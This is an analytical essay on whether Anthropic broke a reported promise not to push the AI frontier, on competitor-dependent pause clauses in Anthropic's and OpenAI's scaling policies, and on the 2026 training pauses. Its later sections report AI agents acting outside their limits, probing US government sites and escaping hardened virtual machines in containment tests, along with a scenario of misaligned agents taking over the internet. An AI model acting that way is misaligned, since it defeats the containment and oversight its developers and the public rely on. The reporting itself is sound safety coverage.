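Anthropic described much more aggressive plans to potential investors in the spring of 2023. A leaked pitch deck described a planned model, Claude-Next, that would be ten times as capable as the strongest AI of the day. According to the deck, the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

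Gwern thought this was compatible with the October 2022 conversation, because a company can be far ahead in what it has built without releasing it. Gwern imagined a market with two leading labs that both held improvements in reserve. Nobody else would spend $10 billion to enter, because the leaders could cut prices or release something better the next day. On this reading, Anthropic could promise investors an unassailable position and still let another company launch first.

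One critic doubted the reported commitment because "anyone" in a pitch deck presumably includes OpenAI, and investors do not usually give billions to a company that has promised not to sell the best product. Gwern replied that OpenAI had raised enormous sums while advising investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". This is a fair answer to the claim that no investor would accept such terms, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic offered them.

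The critic also argued that if Amodei had told investors he hoped for an insurmountable lead while assuring Moskovitz that Anthropic would avoid any meaningful one, one of those statements had to be a lie. A defender of the company answered that start-ups routinely oversell themselves to investors. A more ordinary explanation is that the plan changed between the two statements. Gwern's conversation was in October 2022, and the deck came out after ChatGPT had transformed the market. Another commentator suggested that until about mid-2022 Anthropic had intended to stay at the frontier without moving it much, and that it changed its mind within the following year. The dates fit this explanation, but they might not if Moskovitz's conversation took place later.

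### Whether Claude 3 pushed the frontier

In its March 2024 launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that Claude 3 Opus, the largest of three new models, "outperforms its peers on most of the common evaluation benchmarks for AI systems" and described it as "leading the frontier of general intelligence". The company added that it did not think model intelligence was anywhere near its limits and that it planned frequent updates.

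The size of Opus's lead over GPT-4 depended on the test. On MMLU, a set of exam questions across many subjects, Anthropic reported 86.8% for Opus and 86.4% for GPT-4. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it reported 95.0% for Opus and 92.0% for GPT-4. Of these three tests, only GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, showed a large gap, with Opus at 50.4% and GPT-4 at 35.7%.

Anthropic's headline comparison for Claude 3 used the scores that OpenAI had published for the original GPT-4 a year earlier. OpenAI had since released GPT-4 Turbo, and a defender of the launch pointed out that its November 2023 version did better than Claude 3. The defender argued that matching a year-old rival was consistent even with "staying behind the frontier", since OpenAI had kept scaling and would no doubt soon release something stronger.

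This was a reasonable forecast in March 2024, but OpenAI took longer than it implied, and GPT-4.5 came out almost a year after Claude 3. For part of that time, Anthropic had a good claim to be in the lead. Perrigo judged that Claude 3 was "by some measures" the most capable publicly available AI system when it came out. One critic of the launch said that over the following weeks they had moved towards thinking Opus had meaningfully advanced the frontier.

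Critics also argued that Anthropic was at fault whatever the exact margin. If Claude 3 was no better than its peers, Anthropic's advertising was misleading, and if it was better, Anthropic had done what it had led people to think it would not do. Anthropic kept advertising Claude 3 as the smartest model on the market after the dispute began, so the claim in its announcement was not a one-time mistake by the marketing department.

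One defender argued that the marketing should be discounted because companies exaggerate and their technical staff often disagree with the advertisements. Critics reasonably replied that outsiders can't hold a company to this kind of commitment if they can't use its public claims as evidence of what it has done. Rivals also don't wait for careful benchmark analysis. Another participant noted that the perception of a lead may do more than the lead itself to make competitors race.

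Judging by the launch itself, Claude 3 probably broke the rule Gwern remembered, at least briefly and on some measures. Whether it broke the rule Moskovitz remembered depends on how one reads "meaningfully", and a lead of less than half a point on MMLU is a poor basis for deciding.

### Whether the release was right anyway

Some people who defended the launch cared little about what Amodei had said. They argued that if OpenAI alone had the best model, it would have great pricing power and investors would invest heavily in it. With several comparable models on the market, investors would split their money and expect lower profits from each company. On this view, a strong Claude slowed OpenAI down even though it added a competitor.

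The argument rests on guesses about where the money would otherwise have gone. One critic doubted that Anthropic had made it any harder for OpenAI to raise capital. The defender who had made the case for diverting money then largely conceded the point, saying that most of Anthropic's venture funding would probably have gone to some other AI start-up, and that Google's money would have gone to its own research. Total spending on AI might therefore be no lower. Having more labs at the frontier also makes it harder to agree on a slowdown, although supporters of the launch replied that there was no prospect of such an agreement in 2024.

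Others thought that Anthropic needed a product people wanted to buy if it was to influence the industry. Amodei calls this influence a "race to the top", in which one company's safety practices put pressure on the others to match them. In his November 2026 essay, he wrote that when a candidate accepts a job because of a responsible practice at Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such conversations, he wrote, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

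That mechanism probably has some effect. But as Dubach argued in *Two Anthropics* in May 2026, rival labs may adopt similar safety rules because they face the same regulators. Similar rules at several companies therefore don't prove that the others followed Anthropic. Amodei's story also supports a point the critics made in 2024. If engineers choose an employer for its responsible practices, a reputation for not racing was worth money to Anthropic, whether or not it was deserved.

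In a poll during the dispute, most participants did not think that deploying Claude 3 had increased the risk from AI. One critic objected to treating this as approval, because a launch can be harmless and still break a promise. People who want companies to keep their safety promises have reason to object to a broken one even if it turned out not to matter.

### Intention, commitment and vow

One writer sympathetic to Anthropic argued that it had never promised anything, distinguishing current intentions from commitments that extreme events might override and from solemn vows. In the writer's view, people in the AI safety community tend to hear intentions as commitments or vows, and are then outraged when plans change. The writer's example was the sentence about not wishing to advance capabilities. It expressed a wish, and people often say they wish they didn't have to do something and then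 do it.

That explains the sentence in the essay, but it explains the private accounts less well. Moskovitz and Gwern, who are very different people, both spoke to the chief executive and came away with similar beliefs. Another defender found it implausible that a company with hundreds of staff and billions in investment would ever keep a commitment like this. Perhaps so, but a promise still counts even if it is unlikely to be kept, and in 2022 Anthropic was a much smaller company in a much quieter market.

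Someone who drops a commitment, unlike someone who drops a stated intention, owes at least a warning to the people who relied on it and expects to lose some of their trust. A vow is stronger still, because it is meant to be kept even at great sacrifice. Neither Moskovitz nor Gwern described anything that strong, and Gwern's version allowed Anthropic to push the frontier once a rival had done so first.

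Some people may have relied on Anthropic's reported commitment. Gwern had apparently been sharing research ideas with the company and said after the Claude 3 launch that he would probably stop for a while. Critics believed that some engineers had joined because they thought Anthropic was not racing. Without the date of Moskovitz's conversation with Amodei, we can't tell whether it influenced his decision to invest. He was among the first investors and may have put his money in before they spoke.

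Amodei was probably stating an intention, but firmly enough for listeners to take it as a commitment. He may have meant it as one, but nobody has produced wording that bound Anthropic, and the company was already moving away from it in its 2023 statements.

Altman's "won't for some time" at MIT, like Anthropic's reported commitment, was only an intention, but he said it in public, so anyone could check his words when reporters exaggerated them. The people who cared most about Anthropic's commitment had to compare memories of private conversations, and competitors who had not been part of those conversations had only rumours.

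One participant in the debate suggested a middle category that would have avoided much of the dispute, in which a company follows a policy until it changes it and promises to tell everyone clearly when it does. Competitors would benefit mainly from the promised notice, because they could plan around the policy until they heard of a change, even if they doubted that the policy would last.

### The impression that nobody corrected

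The most lasting complaint concerns Anthropic's silence. One commentator set out three possibilities: staff might have actively spread the idea that Anthropic would not push the frontier, known that many people believed it and let the belief stand because it was useful, or heard it once or twice and thought nothing of it. The commentator considered only the first clearly bad, but argued that a company building dangerous technology should look for such misunderstandings and correct them.

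Hubinger's testimony supports the last possibility, at least for people who joined when he did. He called the affair an honest miscommunication that grew as it passed from person to person. A critic who had talked to more of the people involved offered to bet against that explanation. The critic had also urged Hubinger to ask Anthropic's leaders what they had promised and to whom, but Hubinger was not interested in pursuing it at that point.

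After the Claude 3 launch, Anthropic's leaders almost certainly knew that people believed the company had committed not to push the frontier, because their own employees were arguing about it in public. Anthropic could have settled most of the matter with a short statement that it had never intended a binding commitment, or that it had once had such a policy and dropped it after ChatGPT. Several critics asked it to say one or the other. When the company released its next model that summer, observers were still complaining that it had not clarified its position.

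Hubinger and others did point to the scaling policy of September 2023 as the place where Anthropic had explained itself. Under that policy the company would scale only as fast as its safety measures allowed, and it set no limit on how it stood relative to competitors. But someone who already believed in the earlier commitment could read the policy as an additional restriction. One critic had done just that, taking it to mean that Anthropic would scale responsibly while remaining at or behind the frontier. Gwern's conclusion was gentler: "I should have read the Anthropic RSP more carefully than I did." (RSP stands for Responsible Scaling Policy.)

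Anthropic's silence is hard to excuse because Amodei had set the standard himself. In the 2022 interview with the Future of Life Institute, explaining Anthropic's legal structure, he said it was important to give investors, employees and the outside world correct expectations and then deliver on them, "so no one is surprised by what you're doing". By March 2024, at least one of his first investors was surprised. The best excuse for the silence is that critics were treating every statement from Anthropic as a potential broken promise, which gave the company good reason to say less, and some of their criticism was unfair.

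### The argument after Claude 3

Later models made the dispute over a few benchmark points seem minor. Anthropic's releases came to lead the field regularly, and in November 2026 the company held first place on Artificial Analysis' index. This was incompatible with any version of the reported policy. The remaining questions were whether the policy had ever existed, when Anthropic had abandoned it if so, and what the episode implied about the company's other statements.

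In 2025 critics returned to the dispute in several long posts. One post listed possible explanations for what Moskovitz and Gwern had heard, from mildest to most serious: listeners reading too much into casual remarks, poor communication, a genuine change of mind, deliberate vagueness, and lying. The critic did not claim to know which was right, but argued that all but the mildest should make people more sceptical of Amodei's other reassurances, particularly because he seemed to be good at answering hard questions in person. Even without deciding whether he had been dishonest, a competitor could give little weight to Anthropic's private reassurances if careful listeners can leave a conversation with its chief executive believing in a policy the company does not recognise.

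Another post from 2025 argued that Anthropic's founders had accelerated AI from the start, though its author admitted that the analysis was not balanced. It cited the journalist Karen Hao's reporting that in 2019 Amodei, who helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, argued for scaling the company's language model as fast as possible but not releasing it immediately. Hao's account matches the approach Gwern described three years later, and it suggests that Amodei's restraint, where he showed it, was always about release. People who expected him to hold back on training were probably mistaken about him from the beginning.

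By 2026 critics had moved on to asking whether Anthropic was still a different kind of company. Dubach called it one of the most aggressive frontier scalers, with a valuation of $380 billion. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* focused on a written pledge to pause, which the company had dropped from its scaling policy that February.

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei conceded without reservation that "being ahead also accelerates the field", which was the whole reason for the policy that Moskovitz and Gwern believed in. He also noted that a company can still influence others when it is not in the lead, though less powerfully. But he no longer accepted, if he ever had, that Anthropic should therefore let others go first. He described six years of trying to manage this tension, "surely" imperfectly and with many mistakes, but argued that Anthropic's track record validated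 the overall strategy. He wrote that the company had repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission.

That description is closer to Hubinger's memory of an amorphous strategy than to Gwern's memory of a rule. It is also Amodei's own account, written after Anthropic had taken the lead, and he does not say in it what he had told Moskovitz.

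## Promises to slow down that depend on what competitors do

The policy Gwern remembered depended on what other companies released. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published similar promises, in which the lab holds back only if competitors behave in a certain way, or only while they do.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI made the oldest of these promises in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most valuable human work) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It worried that the late stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety. The charter left the terms to case-by-case agreements but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

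In its charter, OpenAI made a generous offer to help a competitor that pulled ahead. But OpenAI would have judged for itself whether the competitor shared its values and had more than a 50% chance of success. Until it decided that both were true, the promise did not slow OpenAI at all. OpenAI also argued in the charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have any influence.

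OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause as a reason to trust the company's incentives. OpenAI dropped the clause in the new principles it published in April 2026 (Euronews, 2026). Altman had written that month that AGI has a "ring of power" to it, and that the only solution was to share the technology broadly so that nobody held the ring. A promise to help one project finish first fits badly with that view, which may be part of why OpenAI dropped it.

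### Anthropic's policy before 2026

A scaling policy is a lab's published rules for which safeguards must be in place before it trains or releases more capable models. In its first scaling policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind what its models required. It defined scaling broadly, as raising capabilities through more compute or better algorithms, so renaming a model would not have released it from the commitment. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

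Anthropic's promise to slow down depended little on what competitors did. The company could imagine loosening the rules in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, but an ordinary commercial rival did not qualify. In a footnote, Anthropic ruled out using other companies' dangerous models to excuse its own, because that could start a "race to the bottom".

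Anthropic partly changed its position thirteen months later, in a footnote to the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. If a competitor passes a dangerous capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own models would then add little to the total risk. If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall level of risk and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

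The main text still required Anthropic to pause training if a model in pretraining reached a level its security was not ready for. Anthropic kept both passages in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of March 2025. So from October 2024, Anthropic could not skip a required pause, but it could have grounds to relax the requirement if a competitor was careless.

### OpenAI's clause on careless competitors

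In April 2025, OpenAI added a similar clause to its *Preparedness Framework*, its equivalent of Anthropic's policy. The framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. If another developer builds or releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first "rigorously confirm" that the other developer has done so and judge that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

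Critics objected to the clause, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic's footnote was six months older and looser, because Anthropic could have invoked it based on a forecast, before the competitor had passed any threshold, and did not have to remain more protective than that competitor.

OpenAI's framework has a different weakness. The company's internal safety advisory group already considers the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether a release has sufficient safeguards. A careless competitor can therefore affect an ordinary release decision without OpenAI invoking the clause or announcing any adjustment.

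By August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its Astra model had come close to the Critical level for cyberattacks. The new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A lab that carries this overhead while its rivals do not has a reason to look for evidence that the competitor clause applies. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. It seems to have missed that target, because OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which placed the model at the Critical level on 1 September, still linked to the 2025 announcement.

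### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, whether Anthropic had to pause under the original policy depended on its own models and safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed the general undertaking to pause. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. An appendix lists the situations in which it still promises to delay development and deployment:

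- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make strong arguments of that kind. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

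If a competitor merely adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

Anthropic no longer promises any delay in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, or too secretive for Anthropic to tell, which is probably the most common situation. The threshold for "highly capable" is also high. In February, Anthropic's working definition was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Under the previous policy, Anthropic had to strengthen security if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training build biological weapons, and had to pause if it could not provide that security.

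After readers noticed the gap, Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause in any circumstances it thought appropriate. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* stated that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix did not cover. That is some evidence of intent, but a competitor cannot base its plans on it.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

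Anthropic mainly argued that one careful company cannot control the total risk. If it paused while others continued, it said, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen".

In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that its capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. It also said that one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone, citing a report by the research organisation RAND that judged security good enough to stop the most capable states "currently not possible". According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, Anthropic told Business Insider that "heightened competition" was part of the reason for the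 change.

The point about ambiguity is sound. Two weeks before the revision, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross one of its thresholds for automated AI research, but admitted that such assessments were more subjective than it would like. A company has an incentive to keep finding that it has not crossed a threshold if declaring otherwise would bring burdensome duties. Anthropic could also have kept the old pledge and defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet. It rejected this as against the spirit of the policy, and it deserves some credit for that, since fewer people would have noticed weaker definitions than a revised pledge.

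In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. He asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic couldn't.

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who worked on the revision, had expected people to be upset. But he argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers were not following similar ones. This is true of the versions from October 2024 onwards. The 2023 version supports the claim only weakly, since its closest language is the emergency exception for a rogue state.

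A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* accepted that Karnofsky had been open about this, since he had earlier recommended that such commitments include "escape clauses". The commenter objected that other Anthropic employees had not described the policy as conditional on competitors in conversations over several years. As in the dispute over Claude 3, outsiders had heard a firmer promise than the company later recognised. Anthropic always reserved the right to change the policy, so calling the promise "broken" is probably too strong, but people who relied on the 2023 text have a fair grievance.

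### The conditions Anthropic set in June 2026

Anthropic returned to the subject on 4 June. *When AI builds itself* describes handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, a trend that could end with a system designing its own successor. Scientific American quoted Anthropic as saying the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development".

Anthropic wrote that a pause would require several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to agree to stop "under the same conditions", and that each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, which quotes this passage, calls it a proposal for "an extremely complex process of AI arms control". In this passage, Anthropic did not name a capability level at which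 it would itself stop.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who opposes slowing down, thought that a leading lab that wanted a slowdown could simply start one. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), he proposed that the lab with the top-ranked model should not use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else should have access to it. He complained that Anthropic was doing the opposite. Howard thought the frontier would then stop advancing "by definition", which is wrong because the second-placed lab could use the model to overtake the leader. But Anthropic could still take the step he proposed without waiting for anyone.

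### Who decides, and on what evidence

Each lab judges whether its own condition has been met. At OpenAI, the safety advisory group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the scaling policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body. Anthropic says in the appendix that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies and have to use its best judgement. Competitors may get no warning of a change, since Anthropic can publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

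The evidence Anthropic needs is mostly about unreleased models. The leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic would struggle to show that no competitor will soon match it unless competitors say so. Suppose Anthropic had the only highly capable model, and OpenAI announced that it had nothing comparable in training. If Anthropic believed this, it would have to delay until it could make its safety argument. A sincere statement by OpenAI could therefore slow down both labs. But OpenAI would also gain from lying, so Anthropic would have good reason to doubt the statement unless it could check it.

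A condition that covers every competitor is even harder to meet. If five competitors each had an independent 90% chance of making a strong enough safety case, there would be only a 59% chance that all five would make one.

### Two labs waiting for each other

Suppose two labs each sincerely promise to stop training as soon as they have verified that the other has stopped. Both are training when they make the promise, so each checks on the other, finds it training, and carries on. A year later both are still training, and neither has broken its promise. Their behaviour would look the same to an outsider if they had never intended to stop.

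Two labs may both keep training even if each thinks the other will probably stop. Suppose each lab values a joint stop at 3, training while the other stops at 2, both training at 1, and stopping alone, which means losing the race, at −3. Both labs prefer a joint stop to any other outcome. If *p* is the chance that the other lab stops, stopping is worth 3*p* − 3(1 − *p*) on average and training is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Stopping is better only if *p* is above 0.8, so two labs that are each 70% sure the other will stop will both keep training. If stopping alone were worth 0 instead, the threshold would fall to 50%, so anything that makes stopping alone less damaging also makes a joint stop more likely.

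One lab could stop first, but the other would need time to verify that it had. Suppose A is six weeks ahead and B needs ten weeks to verify that A has stopped. If B keeps up its normal pace, A loses its whole lead four weeks before B has to do anything. If A then resumes training, B will find in week ten that A is training, and B's promise to slow down will never have applied.

The labs can avoid this by agreeing to stop on the same date, which is roughly what Anthropic's June conditions describe. They can also speed up verification so that it takes less time than the length of the lead. Anthropic's 2026 policy avoids part of the problem, because a competitor can meet the condition by showing that its models are safe, without stopping first. Anthropic also says it intends to invest in demonstrating its own safety, so a competitor with a similar clause would not have to wait until Anthropic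 had seen evidence from others.

### What competitors learn from the condition

The case for making a promise to slow down depend on competitors is strongest when a competitor is reckless. If a careful lab stops alone, it may lose its customers and best researchers, and a less careful competitor builds the dangerous model anyway. A condition can also discourage rivals from taking advantage of a pause, since they know the careful lab will resume if they catch up. A promise that a company can keep is probably more useful to competitors than a more ambitious one that it later withdraws. In early 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, and OpenAI dropped its promise to step aside about two months later.

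But a competitor that reads Anthropic's appendix also learns that the delay ends when Anthropic loses its lead. The competitor can use the delay to catch up, so the deterrent is weak for any lab that is content to draw level. The clauses that let a lab lower its safeguards have a worse effect, because they give the least careful developer some influence over everyone else's precautions. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than that developer limits the damage, but only slightly if the developer has almost no safeguards.

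An important difference between these promises is whether competitors can do anything to keep the restraint in place. Under Anthropic's 2026 policy, if competitors make a strong case that their models are safe, Anthropic may have to delay until it matches them. Under OpenAI's 2025 clause, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor is careless, but it has no obligation to respond when a competitor is cautious.

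## The pauses and delays announced in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each held back training in the second half of 2026 without waiting for a competitor to do the same. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. In September, it paused training of its most capable models. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining of its next model from November to January. Nine months before that announcement, it had argued that if one company paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace.

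Both of OpenAI's pauses followed incidents in which its AI agents acted outside the limits set for them. Anthropic did not cite an incident.

| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| When work stopped | For two weeks after a July incident, exact dates not given; largest run still on hold on 18 August | 20 September to 1 October | Start moved from November to January |
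| When the public learned of it | 18 August, after the two weeks were over | 25 September; the restart on 23 October | 30 November |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release; the largest planned reinforcement learning run; many uses of the Astra model in research | Training and evaluation of the most capable models, and their internal use with tools | Pretraining of the next model |
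| What continued | Smaller training runs and evaluations; Astra work that met new security rules | ChatGPT and the service that developers pay to use | Work outside that pretraining run |
| Stated reason | The July incident, and early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at cyberattacks | A new incident | A higher standard of safety |
| Condition for resuming | For the largest run, tested safeguards and more evidence of alignment | Confidence in additional safeguards | Satisfactory progress on safety by January |
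| Claimed cost | "Great cost and delays to frontier research", no figure | No figure | At least six weeks, a "substantial" delay |

### What OpenAI stopped in August

The August terms come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which describes several stoppages of different lengths. Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a limited way of executing code "fairly quickly" and then decided case by case which other work could resume. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning was separate. When OpenAI published the post, a significant number of jobs involving Astra were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and it was moving safety and alignment work first.

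The headline of Forlini (2026), *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, leaves out the hold on the largest planned run. That hold was probably more important to a competitor, because it affected the next big gain in capability and had no end date. Someone who read only the headline would have thought the whole episode was over.

OpenAI's two-week pause covered "our latest models intended for deployment", which left out models that OpenAI was training only for research. That exception mattered because the September incident involved an internal research model. The hold covered only the largest planned run, so the second-largest could have gone ahead. OpenAI also did not list pretraining as something it had stopped, so a larger model could have been in pretraining throughout August without contradicting the post.

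The condition for starting the largest run was also loose. OpenAI wanted to learn from smaller runs how the model behaved and whether its safeguards worked, and to have more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. It named no test the model had to pass. That is understandable, since OpenAI was still working out what to measure, but it meant that only OpenAI could say when the condition had been met.

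Within three weeks of the announcement, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Fortune (2026) reported on 8 September that the rollout had started days earlier, and that OpenAI's AI agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. Neither fact contradicts the August post, since OpenAI had not promised to delay Astra's release or do less research. But they make the pause look small, because even while some training was on hold, the company was close to launching its strongest model and its agents could still help design later ones.

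### The September pause

The second stoppage was broader. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its latest generation of models, as well as internal use of those models with tools. ChatGPT and the public service for developers continued as usual.

Accounts differ on when OpenAI's pause began. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the decision to 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed some earlier incidents, though that may be the date of the announcement. The pause lasted 11 days if work stopped on 20 September, the day of the new incident, and six if it stopped on 25 September. A Reuters report published by KSL as *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates the incident to 2 September, which looks like a typo for 20 September.

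OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. The 22-day gap was about twice as long as the pause. During that time, a competitor relying on OpenAI's public statements would have believed that the pause was still in effect. OpenAI may have wanted to write up its new security measures first, since the announcement is mostly about them, but it could have said in one sentence on 1 October that the pause was over.

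OpenAI had said that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It did add safeguards, notably cutting frontier training off from the internet. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that OpenAI set its strongest models to attack its own containment, and that they found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. On 22 October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several more vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, KSL reported. Such tests are meant to find weaknesses, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing its own results. But the condition for resuming was OpenAI's own confidence, and outsiders were still reporting weaknesses three weeks after training resumed.

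The company was also still writing the rules for restarting training. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that an aspiration and said it was working on a framework, then resumed training on 1 October.

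北京商报 reported that OpenAI decided not to restart the training run in which the incident had occurred, and to begin a new one with more measures to keep the model on task. Abandoning a run wastes the computing already used on it. That loss is easier to believe than the days lost to the pause, though OpenAI did not say how much computing it had used.

The other loss was a product, the new model GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back from release on 28 September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Competitors can see a missing release for themselves, unlike an idle training cluster. The gap was short, though, as OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within about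 seven weeks.

OpenAI also said it would probably have to "hit pause" again as AI developed and other issues emerged, according to Condon. Rivals can therefore expect its schedule to slip from time to time, but they can infer less about its strategy from any single pause.

### Amodei's first essay

Two long essays by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, led up to the company's delay. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that labs must improve their models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was OpenAI's July incident, which alarmed him. He thought that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents that were no better aligned might be able to take over the whole internet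 with a network of hijacked computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei also explained why he had not supported the pause that the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023. He thought nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. Models at the time were too weak to deceive or plan coherently, and he compared studying them for signs of danger to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought researchers could now learn a great deal from current models. He believed that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, if spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

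The argument that a slowdown gives labs time to study today's models is a better reason to slow down in 2026 than a reason not to have slowed down in 2023. Institutions take a long time to build, and a lab that had practised stopping in 2023 might have found it easier three years later. But the argument does give competitors a way to test Anthropic's conduct. If Anthropic is slowing down to study today's models, it should be able to show what it learned.

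The September essay proposed a three-step plan. Companies would give outside evaluators employee-like access, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination between companies were legally difficult and would need government support. He also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

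For about eleven weeks, Anthropic called for a slowdown without announcing one of its own. On 5 November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The estimate came from METR, which Anthropic had invited to examine its internal data and interview its staff. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and believed that help from AI accounted for much of the increase.

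### The second essay

In the November essay, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. It would require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and auditing, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI could improve AI, and block the training or release of models above certain capability levels unless safety had improved to match. He wanted federal law mainly to set a minimum standard that US states could exceed, and he opposed letting companies escape liability for harm by complying with it. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his passages on state law and liability with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

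Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", citing the benefits of AI, the danger of authoritarian states building it first, and his belief that it can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. He therefore presented the postponed run as a way of pacing development, though many readers called it a pause. The distinction matters because a company that thinks pausing is a mistake is telling its competitors that it will resume, and Amodei also told them in which month.

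Amodei described recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, labs have for years used models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other, an AI system would build its successor without human intervention or understanding, and that successor would do the same. He thought the second might soon be possible and that no company should attempt it. He proposed the speed limit to draw a line between the two. It would be a legal waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a lab could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

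Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait "as an experiment" instead of that proposal, and Amodei called the wait a first small step. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated that even over six generations of models, these waits would add up to only 84 days.

A 14-day wait would probably set Anthropic back by less than 14 days, because its researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. If the new model let them work one and a half times as fast, they would miss out on seven days' worth of work at the old speed, which they could make up in less than five days once the wait was over. On the same assumption, a 90-day wait would set them back by 30 days. The legal proposal could change a competitor's plans, while Anthropic's version is too short to do much except show that a wait is workable, which may be enough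 for an experiment.

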